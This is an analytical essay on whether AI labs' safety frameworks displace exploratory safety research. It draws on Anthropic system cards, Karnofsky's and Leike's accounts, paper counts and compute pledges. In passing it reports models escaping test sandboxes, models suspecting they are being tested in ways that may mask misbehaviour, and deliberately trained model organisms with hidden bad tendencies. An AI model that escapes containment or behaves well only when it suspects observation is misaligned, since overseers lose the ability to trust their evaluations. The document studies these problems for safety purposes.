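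Zvi worries that a series of small updates could preserve an argument after it has stopped being credible, because each new model looks only slightly worse than the last. He accepts the method for now, given how often Anthropic releases models. In the November update, the alignment assessment supported claim 3 less strongly than before, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it thought the other evidence was more than enough. If that happens with several models in a row, somebody should rebuild the argument from the beginning.

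### Inside an alignment assessment

Anthropic starts with behaviour, using an automated assessment to score how well a model keeps to Claude's constitution. It reports the result for every model it assesses. If the company assessed Heron, it might have another model play thousands of users, some asking Heron to cover up a mistake, and have a third model grade the conversations. People could then read the worst conversations. The automated assessment is fast enough to repeat for each release and can cover many more situations than a team could write by hand.

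Anthropic also tested the 5.2 models in more than 1,800 scenarios using a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from outside files and systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped far less often than Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. The 5.2 models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

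Suppose Heron suspects a test in 60 of 100 test conversations and misbehaves in 3 of the 100. If suspicion has no effect on its behaviour, researchers might expect it to misbehave in about 3 per cent of real conversations. But if Heron always behaves well when it is suspicious, all three failures came from the other 40 conversations, and the rate in real conversations that arouse no suspicion could be 7.5 per cent. More test conversations of the same kind would make both estimates more precise but would not show which one applies.

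Researchers could use interpretability to separate these possibilities. They could look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when Heron writes that it suspects a test, then check whether the pattern also appears when Heron doesn't write this. They could also weaken the pattern and run the conversations again. If Heron behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on suspicion. For comparison, the researchers would need to weaken unrelated patterns by a similar amount, since interfering with a model can make it behave worse simply by damaging it.

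Anthropic had aimed to use interpretability to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its former safety goals, the company says that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards include evidence from it. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic used it alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Interpretability adds evidence that doesn't depend on taking the model's words and actions at face value. How much it adds is less clear, because Anthropic doesn't say in the archive which of its conclusions would have been different without it.

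The assessment itself also needs testing. Researchers test it with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a hidden bad tendency. They then run the usual assessment and see whether it finds the problem. If the assessment missed the tendency, the team would have to trust it much less when it found no problems in Claude.

A good score on this exercise is weaker evidence than it looks. An assessment that caught the problem in all ten test models could still miss about a quarter of such models, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A tendency that arises by accident in ordinary training also may not resemble one that a researcher introduced deliberately. Anthropic says it tested its alignment arguments with model organisms and published the findings, but less extensively than it had intended.

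Outside organisations also test the models. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. The version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so METR's findings on ability are more likely to overstate what the released model can do than to understate it. Its findings on behaviour may not apply to the released model, because a company can change how a model behaves late in training.

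### How much of this science the framework brought in

Anthropic's researchers were publishing work on interpretability in 2021, two years before the company had a safety framework. Anthropic was also carrying out alignment assessments before it publicly promised to do so. When it set that goal in February 2026, it wrote that its current practices were "already fairly similar". Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview listed a wide-ranging alignment assessment separately from the tests for its Responsible Scaling Policy. These methods therefore didn't originate with the framework, and the framework probably wasn't the reason Anthropic first decided to use them on new models.

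It more plausibly changed how regularly the company uses them and for what purpose. The February goal called for an assessment before the public release of any model significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report, and within a reasonable time for internal models that posed notable new risks. A finding about a model's internal activity could now affect the company's stated level of risk, which gives an interpretability researcher a stronger argument for computing power than the promise of an interesting paper. In terms of the multitask theory, this makes part of her work easier for an employer to measure.

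The goal did less for the difficult parts. Anthropic was highly confident of meeting the behavioural requirements but only moderately confident of meeting the interpretability ones, and it warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time before release. Between 24 July and 9 November 2026 it published system cards at intervals of 39, 21 and 48 days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks after the previous one. Researchers on such a schedule have good reason to prefer a method that worked on the last model to one that might explain more but would take six months.

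Anthropic made some allowance for slow research. The Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, let staff use a new model temporarily before its audit was complete. This gives researchers more time but exposes the company to the model before the audit's findings are known. Public releases have no such allowance. The planned tests with model organisms fell short even though they had a published target date, and Anthropic retired the goal in October.

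Measuring AI progress may be a better example of research that the framework drew in. Deciding whether progress has doubled requires separating the effects of automation from those of staff and computing power, and working out how much faster research goes when one part of it takes little effort. Economists of science would recognise the problem, and the answer matters well beyond one company. The framework was only partly responsible for this work, since McCandlish says that Anthropic began the METR review because it expected progress to keep accelerating, which would have concerned it with or without a threshold.

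The requirements of a risk argument also limit the scope of an assessment. The February goal was tied to more capable models and to notable risks, so an ordinary model with a strange new habit might not have required an assessment. In practice Anthropic has looked more widely, reporting on the alignment of Opus 5 even though it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. When a model is assessed, researchers need to know whether its suspicion of tests could be hiding something dangerous, but not why the suspicion grew from one model to the next. Heron's deference to doctors might lower its honesty score by a fraction of a point, and its developer could launch it without anyone finding out whether the habit came from medical textbooks or from the people who rated its answers.

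## What people inside the laboratories report

If Heron's developer never investigated that habit, some of its staff would know whether they had been too busy with an evaluation, short of computing power or not interested. A few people at Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described how safety work competes for resources there. Holden Karnofsky says parts of Anthropic's policy diverted effort, though mostly from one kind of protective work to another. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, said product launches and a shortage of computing power had hindered safety work there.

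### Karnofsky's complaints about the old policy

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, where his main job was its scaling policy, and a month later he began pushing for a complete revision. When Anthropic published that revision in February 2026, he explained it in a long personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

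He also has a large financial interest in the company because he is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. One reader was astonished that people had discussed the essay at such length without mentioning this.

He has reason to say these policies worked, because he helped invent them, but also to say the old version did harm, because he led the rewrite. The old version also implied that Anthropic might have to stop training models, which would have been very expensive for its owners. He is probably most reliable when he criticises his own judgement, as when he admits that he helped promote goals he now considers unreachable.

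He argues that a policy can require a huge amount of compliance work for a modest gain in safety. He says the people who care most about safety often do much of this work, and risk "being diverted from what should be their top priorities." He describes this as a general risk, but elsewhere he says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work on safeguards and risk assessment every day. Still, he doubts that the policy ever made people sacrifice all their other objectives. He gives no figures for the hours or people involved.

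Karnofsky's point about who does the work helps explain how a company could do more safety work while its safety researchers do less of what they think matters. Suppose a new requirement takes six people a year to meet, and Heron's developer takes four from its product teams and two from its safety researchers. The company then has four more people working on safety, but two fewer working on the safety researchers' own projects.

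### Protecting the weights and neglecting the rest

Karnofsky's most specific example is about security. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which he thinks was good. It also focused them on protecting model weights, especially with egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because a weights file is very large, a low limit gives staff time to notice a theft. If Heron's weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 50 days to copy them.

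He calls these controls "a pretty good bet" but worries that Anthropic underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. A limit on outgoing data does little to stop an intruder who uses a stolen password to read a few pages of research plans.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, in which case he believes Anthropic probably met it even without the bandwidth controls. The company may therefore have put much of its effort into controls that were insufficient under the first interpretation and unnecessary under the second.

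This fits multitask theory, which predicts that people will neglect work that is harder to show to an employer. But both kinds of work here are security, and most of it is engineering rather than research. This is evidence that a framework can distort priorities within safety work, but not that it prevented any study of model behaviour.

### Levels that nobody could reach

Staff generally understood that the next levels of the old policy would require them to protect the weights against government-backed attackers, and perhaps make the safeguards resist such attackers too. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

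He says the urgency of the ASL-3 work then disappeared. The requirement was meant to push staff forward, but it had left them without a useful next step. They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of resources, or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon.

The burden of crossing a higher threshold also affected risk assessment. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

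That reassurance is hard to check, because someone who has given in to such pressure may sincerely believe that he hasn't. He published the essay in the same month as Anthropic's admittedly subjective assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. His account gives outsiders a reason to want the evidence behind that assessment, though it doesn't show that the assessment was wrong.

### What makes a good goal

From these cases, Karnofsky concludes that a public safety goal works best if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it is still worth pursuing if circumstances change. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he would get a faster time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. His judgements of the old goals are roughly these:

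| Goal | Ambitious? | Achievable? | Robustly beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks on weapons questions | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Unsure, since weaker protection across more subjects might have been better |
| ASL-3 security, leaving out sophisticated insiders | Not very | Yes | Unsure, since broader security might have mattered more |
| ASL-3 security, including sophisticated insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Unsure, for the same reason |
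| Protection against government-backed attackers at higher levels | Yes | No, without a pause or something close to one | Not if Anthropic had to slow down alone |

Karnofsky's test is useful for choosing safeguards but awkward for exploratory research. The researcher who noticed Heron's deference to doctors can commit to spending six months on it, but she can't promise that she will find the cause by June or that the cause will matter. If a laboratory published only goals that its staff were confident of achieving, it would probably leave out her project, although it could still publish a goal for how many people it assigns to open-ended work.

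In a footnote about the research on jailbreak filters, Karnofsky concedes that the researchers might have done something better with their time, but says he has a bias towards projects with "tangibly useful outputs". The reviewers in the earlier illustration, who saw only part of the value of exploration, had much the same bias.

But he doesn't say the old policy crowded out basic science. His complaint is mainly that people worked on less useful safeguards when they could have worked on more useful ones. He says much of Anthropic's current work on risks from misaligned models has large exploratory components, and that it's very hard to know whether it will succeed. His silence about any loss of exploratory research is only weak evidence that none was lost, because managers tend to notice when an important security task is late but may never hear about a question that nobody had time to ask.

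He started pushing for the change three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so he didn't invent all of his objections afterwards to defend the decision to make the change. But he wrote the essay to explain that decision, and he may have remembered the episodes that supported it more readily than the weeks when the old policy caused no trouble.

### How critics answered him

Critics who replied to the essay focused more on broken promises than on how staff had spent their time. Oliver Habryka, who had argued since 2023 for slowing AI progress directly, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He agreed that the old policy was unworkable but thought Anthropic should be accountable for abandoning it. Another critic said people had made career decisions because they expected the company to pause if the danger became too great. Karnofsky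 thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen.

If the critic is right about careers, the old policy may have brought safety researchers to Anthropic who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Some of them could have done exploratory work, and Anthropic would have attracted them with a promise that Karnofsky now regards as a mistake. An account of how the policy used staff time should also include the staff it attracted.

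One critic also feared that Anthropic would invest less in precautions once it no longer had to stop if it lacked them. Karnofsky replied to similar doubts that public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would still be a strong incentive. His mention of performance reviews is evidence for the economic argument, because it suggests that published safety goals can affect how the company judges individual employees. A researcher doing exploratory work outside those goals would have to impress her reviewers in some other way.

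### A research leader's plan

*The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic with a broad, long-term mandate, describes what the company would need to accomplish for the development of AI beyond human level to go well. It lists 19 goals for the period before AI can do any job that a person can do remotely. One goal is to write a good scaling policy, and many of the others support it. The list also includes better alignment training, interpretability and a small programme on the welfare of AI systems.

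In his plan, safety cases connect the policy to research. Researchers would keep a few draft safety cases for situations the company might face. They would rank their policy-related research by how likely it was to contribute to a draft, and revise the drafts as they learned more. If a draft for Heron assumed that monitoring would keep working on larger models, someone could measure how well it worked on models of several sizes and look for a trend.

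Bowman includes basic science in this plan, such as research on how models generalise from their training, how risks grow with a model's size and how to delete dangerous abilities. But he wants this work to be "opportunistic", filling a gap in a safety case when a small project can do it. Interpretability gets a much longer commitment as one of Anthropic's main research bets. This arrangement is good for researchers who work on interpretability or whose question fits a gap, but less good for someone with a question about ordinary model behaviour that would take three years to answer.

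Such a question could still fit Bowman's wider list. He wants researchers to produce clear demonstrations of emerging risks, and he gives as an example Anthropic's earlier results on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with users. The researcher studying Heron could argue that deference to doctors is closely related to sycophancy. But her case would be stronger if she already had a striking result, and she is still asking for the time to look for one.

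Bowman also expects that safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring, may be as important as conventional alignment research in the early period, mainly because progress on them is probably easier to measure. This is a sensible reason to choose a project when time is short, but it is also the way economic theory predicts that harder-to-measure work would lose support. Bowman is a scientist with a long-term mandate, so the preference for measurable work doesn't have to come from managers or a compliance office.

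More than a year before Karnofsky's essay, Bowman warned that a policy with too much detail too soon could commit Anthropic to "needless costly busywork", because nobody could yet know where the most important work would be. His warning was therefore not based on hindsight about the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's October 2024 comments on its three-monthly tests also support his concern about diverted effort.

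But Bowman also wanted the policy to be strong enough that another developer could copy it, put a sceptic about AI risk in charge of it, and still behave safely or at least fail visibly. Karnofsky thinks this was never a good goal, because nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules detailed enough for that. A policy that can constrain a sceptic has to specify researchers' work closely, which leaves willing researchers less freedom to do something better.

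*The Checklist* is a plan, not a record of how Anthropic assigned its staff. Bowman published it with the company's permission and said that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. When he defended the new policy in 2026, he said Anthropic had misjudged the political environment. He didn't mention wasted research time. Although this was a brief public comment, it doesn't further support Karnofsky's complaint about diverted effort.

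### Why Leike left OpenAI

Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. The team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. Most release tests don't address this problem because current models are far from that capable. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a forum post that collected the announcements, reproduces Leike's statement. He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months and was finding it harder and harder to do its research. He also said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

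Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on subjects including preparedness, monitoring, security, alignment and societal impact. He didn't blame the Preparedness Framework. In his account, products were taking priority over both research linked to a framework and longer-term research.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more computing power. The team never received anything close to the share OpenAI had publicly promised. It did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. This counts as crowding out because the researchers knew what they wanted to do but couldn't get the computing power to do it.

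The timing suggests causes other than the framework, since OpenAI did not publish its first one until 18 December 2023. One source said the problems had existed since the team began in July. Five others said the shortage became worse after November, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

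The framework could still have added to the pressure. In that first version, OpenAI named Superalignment among the teams the Preparedness team would call on, which would have taken some of Superalignment's time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn thinks their reply emphasized testing models then in development much more than theoretical approaches to controlling future ones. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders preferred the kind of research that a framework requires. The forum post's writer thought the reply had no real substance.

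Pressure not to speak may also have skewed which accounts are available. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares worth a great deal of money. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Altman said he had not known about the provision on shares, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was correcting its paperwork.

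These terms probably kept some complaints from the public, including any about the framework. But people who resign over safety are also more likely to speak publicly than people who are content with their projects. A junior researcher whose manager turned down her study in favor of an evaluation might have little to gain by speaking up, and might never learn the reason for the decision.

### The team that should have benefited

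If frameworks move resources towards threshold-driven research, the Preparedness team should have been the clearest beneficiary at OpenAI. The team's leadership has changed often. Aleksander Madry, its former head, moved to another role, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the next year that Candela had quietly left the post to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He said he wanted to return to hands-on technical work after years in management, a reason with no obvious connection to research freedom.

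In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness and offering a base salary of $550,000 plus shares, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The new head would develop threat models, run capability evaluations and set thresholds, and the results would directly affect release decisions. The salary suggests that OpenAI valued the position. But the turnover and the disputed 2026 report that the company had disbanded the team suggest that the team was not steadily taking resources from others at the company.

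Evaluators also reported having too little time. TechBriefly (2025) relayed testers' claims that OpenAI had given them six months to examine GPT-4 but less than a week for o3. They had found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months of testing. The report attributes the shorter testing period to competition, especially from companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These claims are anonymous and second-hand, so they deserve limited weight, but they match Leike's view that safety work competed for resources mainly with products.

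Pressure to release models faster could reduce both threshold-driven and exploratory research. Suppose Heron's developer spends twelve weeks on evaluations and eight on exploration for each model, then moves to a faster release schedule and spends three weeks on evaluations and none on exploration. The team has lost three quarters of its evaluation time as well as all its exploration time, and the framework may be the reason it kept the remaining three weeks. But because evaluations have risen from 60 per cent of the research to all of it, someone who looked only at the percentages might conclude that the framework had displaced exploration.

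All of this testimony is about Anthropic and OpenAI, so it offers little evidence of how Google DeepMind divides its research. Even these two companies differ widely. Karnofsky describes Anthropic as having taken its policy so seriously that it distorted some priorities, while Leike describes OpenAI as having given safety work too little priority.

### A dispute about talent across the whole field

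Habryka also made a much broader claim in his reply to Karnofsky, that most of the AI safety field's resources had gone into one plan. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would develop evaluations to show when a model was dangerous, and people in companies and governments would develop the commitments that should follow. In his view, this decision affected the field's use of talent more than any other, and evaluations became the field's most popular and prestigious work.

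When another commenter objected that he was overstating this, Habryka estimated that around 60 per cent of talent and funding had moved to plans of this kind. He gave the figure as his impression, without a count to support it. It is a claim about the whole field, and in the same reply he said he was excluding the laboratories when judging how few places work on understanding or reducing misalignment. So it can't show that 60 per cent of safety researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI were working on evaluations and commitments.

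The commenter who objected pointed to research on techniques for reducing misalignment, such as Redwood Research's, and said METR and Apollo had moved away from the original plan at least a year earlier. In an older discussion, a defender of scaling policies had said that evaluations had attracted many people, but only a handful were then working out the conditional commitments themselves. The 60 per cent figure therefore depends on whether evaluations with no commitment attached count as part of the plan.

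A METR representative also disputed the idea that the organization had used up much of the field's talent, especially its experienced technical people. The representative said that only about two or three current employees had been working full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another commenter disagreed and listed 14 staff members who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably otherwise have been working on something related. The representative replied that several of them had never had a full-time job in technical safety, and that one had come straight from an undergraduate degree.

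METR counted the people who left a full-time job in the field, but crowding out depends on what people would have done otherwise. The graduate didn't leave a safety job to join METR, but might have joined an interpretability team if evaluations had been less prestigious. The critic's question is therefore closer to the right one, although nobody can answer it reliably from a staff list.

Laboratories recruit many of their safety researchers from the same community, so a change in which work that community finds prestigious could affect exploratory research inside the laboratories. A manager might have the budget for an open-ended project but find that the best candidates want to build evaluations. If that happened, the number of applicants for exploratory posts should have fallen relative to evaluation posts after 2023, which the laboratories could check in their records.

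## Counts of papers, staff and computing power

Laboratories keep their recruitment records private, but anyone can count the papers they publish. Three studies have counted them for parts of the period since 2020. None was designed to test whether safety frameworks displaced other research, so their categories are poorly suited to that question. Figures for staff and computing power would be more useful, but very few are public.

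### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on technical research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that one of the companies had put on its website or whose first author worked there. They put each paper into the one category that fitted it best.

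| Area | Papers | What might encourage or discourage companies |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes products more helpful, often quickly |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts technical recruits; indirect benefits for products |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Lets companies sell models for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Supports claims of safety and helps satisfy regulators |
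| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Some remedies would make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Makes models more reliable, but some of the work is very theoretical |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 (3%) | Pays off too slowly |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Helps with privacy law and safety cases |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Risks bad publicity, new rules and legal liability |
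| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Hard to say which company is to blame for a failure |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Could allow wider use, but brings little publicity |

Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern by the incentives of reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training with human feedback is the easiest case to explain, since it began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much better products. Interpretability is harder to explain because most customers never notice it. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may matter more here than any general incentive.

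They cite safety frameworks as a reason companies run evaluations, but don't treat the frameworks as a separate incentive. They also think companies may prefer to develop evaluations themselves so they can shape the tests, perhaps by making them easier to pass.

Some of their forecasts are now out of date. They expected companies to remain reluctant to study model organisms, although they thought Anthropic might continue. Anthropic later made such tests a public goal, though it did less than it had planned. They found no papers on control, but expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. In 2026, OpenAI began monitoring its most capable models during training, which is close to what they meant by control.

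Only nine of the 80 papers were about evaluations, the work most closely tied to frameworks. This is weak evidence of what frameworks do, because the count mostly covers research from before they took effect. Anthropic's framework was in force for about ten of the 31 months, OpenAI's for seven and Google DeepMind's for two. The count is also so small that reclassifying four papers as evaluations work would raise that share from 11 to 16 per cent.

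### A larger count and its gaps

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of safety that includes what happens after a model's release. From 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from six American universities and five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft). They made the first selection by keyword search, then used an OpenAI model to check it and sort the papers into eight categories. They credited a company with half a paper if half of a paper's authors worked there.

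On that basis, companies wrote 255 of the safety papers, or 37 per cent, and universities wrote 438. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Both areas grew markedly between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, although Strauss and colleagues show this in a chart without giving percentages.

The second period includes the first safety frameworks, but it begins just after the launch of ChatGPT, which gave every company a product to train and test. Strauss and colleagues blame the growth in testing on commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk. They believe the same philosophy shaped the companies' risk frameworks. If so, the frameworks and the growth in testing share a cause, and some of that growth would have happened without any framework.

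They found very little research on how models affect people in ordinary use. Their search for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and similar subjects found 67 company papers, or 4 per cent of the companies' research on generative AI. The universities' share was 6 per cent. The 4 per cent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, so it doesn't support the claim in AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of the study, that 96 per cent of companies' "safety" output stops before release.

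One group of search terms covers sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. Companies wrote six of the papers that matched these terms, and universities wrote 16. None dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

Those six papers are 0.4 per cent of the companies' total, and the universities' 16 are also about 0.4 per cent of theirs. Universities have no safety frameworks and don't have to clear models for launch. If frameworks were the main reason companies neglected these subjects, universities should have studied them noticeably more. The comparison is imperfect, since university researchers have much less access to data on how people use models and may follow the companies' lead. Still, the similar shares suggest that much of the neglect has other causes.

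The search terms also affect the result. A paper on Heron's deference to doctors would join the six if its abstract used the word "sycophancy", but would count as medical research if the abstract mentioned clinicians instead.

### Newer papers, counted across the field

Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in IEEE Access in 2026, but their data still ended in March 2025. *Whose Safety?*, which appeared in November 2026, has more recent data. It covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, almost all from machine learning and language processing venues. Interpretability accounts for 35 per cent, red-teaming for 19 per cent and alignment training for 18 per cent.

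Of the 2,182 papers counted in *Whose Safety?*, 28 (1.3 per cent) are about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Frameworks cover these subjects extensively, but the low percentage does not show that they have hardly affected research inside the laboratories. *Whose Safety?* breaks its papers down by venue rather than by company, and a handful of laboratories could have changed their priorities completely with little effect on the overall figures.

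*Whose Safety?* also found that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69 per cent of papers on AI ethics. The preference for automated scoring therefore extends well beyond laboratories with frequent launches. Cost and the habits of the field probably explain much of it.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

The best-known figure for resources comes from July 2023, when OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn's sources told Fortune that the team got far less and that it drew on the company's regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

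The promise was also difficult to check. According to Quartz, one of those sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent each year for four years or 5 per cent a year. The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. The team would be due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 250 units a year by 2026, it could keep its promise while giving the team 2 per cent of its computing power that year.

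Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. It's hard to say how far this fell short of the promise without knowing what total the percentage refers to. The age of the hardware also matters, because an old chip does less work per hour than a new one.

This episode is a reason to be cautious about inferring a laboratory's resources from its public commitments, including its framework. The Superalignment pledge contained a number, unlike the frameworks' promises of sufficient resources, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether OpenAI was keeping it until people familiar with the team spoke to reporters.

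### Departures, closures and mergers

Staffing is even harder to measure. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report from May 2024 that OpenAI would fold the disbanded Superalignment team into broader research. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, first author on the experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Steven Bills, who also left, was first author on a study that used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in the much smaller GPT-2.

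Both of those papers came out in 2023, so a count of OpenAI's papers up to July 2024 includes research by people who had left by August. A laboratory's publication record can look strong for a year or more after the researchers responsible for it have left.

However, the eight departures don't show how many staff OpenAI had, how many people it hired or what the remaining researchers worked on. They also don't show a loss to the field, since Leike, for example, went on to similar research at Anthropic.

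When a company closes a team, the research continues if the members keep their projects and report to someone else, but it has probably ended if they move to product work. The company may describe either change as a merger. The disputed report about OpenAI's preparedness team leaves it similarly unclear whether threshold-driven work has ended.

Mergers can also change publication counts. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023, five months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. Delaney and colleagues count Google Brain's papers only from the merger onwards. The company's count could therefore rise just before the frameworks appeared, even if the same researchers kept publishing at the same rate. Strauss and colleagues avoid this problem by combining Google and DeepMind throughout.

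### What publication counts leave out

Laboratories report much of their threshold-driven research in system cards rather than papers. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, so the four that Anthropic published between July and November 2026 would not count. A laboratory could therefore double its work on evaluations without adding a paper to the total.

Outside organisations also do some of the work. Active Site's biology trial, for example, probably wouldn't count as laboratory research under Delaney and colleagues' rules, even though an industry body helped to fund it. Studies of this size get no extra weight when they are counted. Strauss and colleagues include research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a short post could count as much as a trial lasting months.

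Companies also withhold some results because publishing them would be hazardous. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness research, since a paper on how to resist attacks may help attackers. They consider interpretability relatively safe to publish. Because of this withholding and the system cards, counts of published papers probably understate threshold-driven research more than exploratory research.

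Commercial secrecy could also affect the number of papers a laboratory publishes. Strauss and colleagues found a general fall in published research between 2023 and 2024, particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. Fewer exploratory papers from Google DeepMind could therefore mean that it is doing less exploratory research, or that it is doing the same amount and publishing less of it.

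Categories based on subject matter also do not show why a laboratory chose a project. Anthropic may study jailbreaks because of a threshold in its safety framework, and a university may study them out of curiosity, but both studies would be classed as robustness or red-teaming. None of the three studies has a category for exploratory research, so it is spread across the others. Strauss and colleagues put several papers on sycophancy under alignment, then searched for them separately because they were not visible in the main categories.

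Even distinctive threshold-driven research can be hard to find. Strauss and colleagues cite only four papers on moderation and filtering, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* isn't among them, though it appeared in early 2025, within the period they covered. Either the search missed it or the model put it in another category.

Counting citations doesn't solve these problems. Strauss and colleagues count 17,709 citations for OpenAI, but note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on human feedback that has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise the company's total by nearly three quarters.

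A count with none of these faults could still be misleading. If a laboratory published three times as many evaluations as before and three times as many exploratory papers, the rise in evaluations would not be a sign that they were crowding out exploratory work, because the laboratory might only have grown.

### Records that would measure displacement

To measure displacement directly, a laboratory would need monthly records of staff time and computing power for each project. The records should begin well before a threshold takes effect, because preparation starts early. Anthropic was already running public tests of its filters three months before it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. A comparison starting that spring would have counted much of the threshold's effect as ordinary activity.

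Staff should write down the reason for each project when it begins, since a manager can easily describe a finding from exploratory work as compliance work afterwards. Some projects will serve both purposes. An analyst could count these first as threshold-driven and then as exploratory. If exploratory work declines under both counts, the result doesn't depend on how she classified the mixed projects. Records of computing power should include the type of chip and how long each project waited for it.

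The analyst would also need a comparison group. Suppose Heron's developer adopts a threshold whose tests must run on the developer's largest machines. Some exploratory projects use those machines, while others use smaller ones that the tests don't need. Before the developer adopts the threshold, each group uses 1,000 machine-hours a month. A year later, the projects on the large machines use 600 a month and the others use 900.

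Figures for the second group suggest that exploratory work would have fallen by about 10 per cent anyway, to 900 hours on the large machines. The threshold would then account for the other 300 hours. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the threshold. It would overstate the loss if researchers moved to the smaller machines because they couldn't get time on the large ones. Records of who worked on which project would show whether they moved.

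OpenAI was reviewing its computing allocations every quarter in 2023, so it should already have part of such a record. A company might refuse to publish the raw figures because competitors would learn how much computing power it has. It could instead publish separate indexes for exploratory work, threshold-driven work and safety research as a whole, with the first quarter set at 100 in each.

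## Exploratory research that went on, and questions that lack it

No laboratory publishes indexes like these, but Anthropic published a list of its safety research directions six months before it had a framework. Most of those directions were still active in late 2026. Researchers also made several surprising discoveries about model behaviour when they had no threshold to assess. Some questions seem to get too little attention, though cost, secrecy and commercial priorities often explain this at least as well as frameworks do.

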